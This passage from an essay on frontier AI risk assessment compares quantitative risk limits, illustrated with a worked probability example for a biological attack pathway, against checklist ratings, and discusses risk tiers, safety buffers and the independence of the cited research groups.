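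For the biological pathway, suppose a regulator decides that the chance of a successful attack within five years must not exceed 0.1%. With AI, the probabilities of the four steps other than design multiply to 1%, so the total stays within the limit only if the chance of finding a workable design is 10% or less, which becomes the capability threshold. The model in the table raises the chance of finding a workable design to 40% and therefore needs stronger safeguards. If better screening cut the chance of obtaining DNA to 5%, the probabilities of the four steps would multiply to 0.1%, and no level of design ability would breach the limit.

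The threshold is only as reliable as the other numbers used to calculate it, though. If groups were three times as likely to try, it would fall from 10% to 3.3%. If they were a tenth as likely, it would rise to 100%, so no threshold would be needed. AI companies are badly placed to know which estimate is right, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments estimate what malicious groups can do. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

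One argument for setting a limit in advance is that it prevents people from deciding what is acceptable after they have seen the result. But Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Outsiders may find it harder to spot a skewed estimate than a limit chosen to suit the result. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty, none of which can be settled by calculation alone.

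Limiting each company's risk separately can also leave the total risk too high. If ten companies each accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the chances are independent, society faces a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. Caputo and colleagues give this as a reason for common standards, since nobody can add up risks that every company measures differently.

### What a checklist does better

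Checklists take less time than more elaborate methods, and their results can be easier to compare. Someone who knows the field can rate two dozen threats on all four criteria in a day or so, and a newcomer can read the table in minutes. If the anchors stay the same, raters can compare this year's table with last year's. Quantitative models take much longer, and two models of the same threat may break it into different steps, which makes them hard to compare.

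Readers can also easily overlook the judgements behind a model's parameters. If the estimated chance that a group tries to make a pathogen is lowered from 20% to 2%, the final figure falls from 0.4% to 0.04%. A minister who saw only the final figure wouldn't know that it rested on one person's guess about terrorists' intentions. An irreversibility rating of 4 out of 5 is obviously a judgement, and anyone can check it against its anchor and disagree. Ziosi and colleagues also worry that numbers can conceal uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

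These are good reasons not to model everything, but weaker reasons to rely on checklists alone, because a rater who writes "likely" has also guessed at terrorists' intentions without recording the guess. A model is easier to criticise than a checklist if its author publishes every parameter, but harder if the author reports only the result. Even rough inputs can be useful if the decision doesn't depend on their exact values. In the biological example, screening cuts the risk by 90% whether the chance that a group tries is 2% or 20%.

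### Combining the methods

The Oxford meeting discussed risk tiers, which are levels of expected harm that each come with a response chosen in advance, and concluded that the method for defining them should depend on the threat. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever they are feasible. Where the margin of error would be unacceptably large, assessors should define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. They should define tiers by a model's capabilities only if scenarios don't work either. Most company policies define tiers by capabilities, which the meeting considered the last resort.

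Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is best suited to numerical estimates because it has an established record of attacks as a baseline, victims report many incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. They consider loss of control much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely, and damage to fundamental rights may never be quantifiable.

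They also recommend safety buffers, which should be wider where measurements are less certain and the danger is greater. With better screening, the estimated chance of a biological attack was 0.04%, below the limit of 0.1%. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the true figure could be as high as 0.2%, and a cautious regulator would treat the system as over the limit until someone had narrowed the uncertainty.

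The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues supports mixed methods only indirectly, since it sets out unsolved problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards allow risks to be described in words, on rough scales or in numbers, depending on the purpose. A mixed assessment would face two of the unsolved problems they list: how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and experiments into one model, and how to express a threat that consists of many interacting scenarios.

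Many of the same people wrote these works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Wisakanto helped write both Oxford papers, to which SaferAI researchers also contributed, and Schuett worked on both the 2024 proposal for risk limits and *Risk Tiers*. None of the works tests whether a mixed approach leads to better decisions than a checklist.

Until someone does, it is probably sensible to use a checklist to sort many threats and to model the few where a decision depends on the details. But then nobody will model a threat that the checklist missed or underrated. An organisation that can build ten models could use one for a threat chosen at random from near the bottom of its list, to check whether the checklist ranked it correctly.
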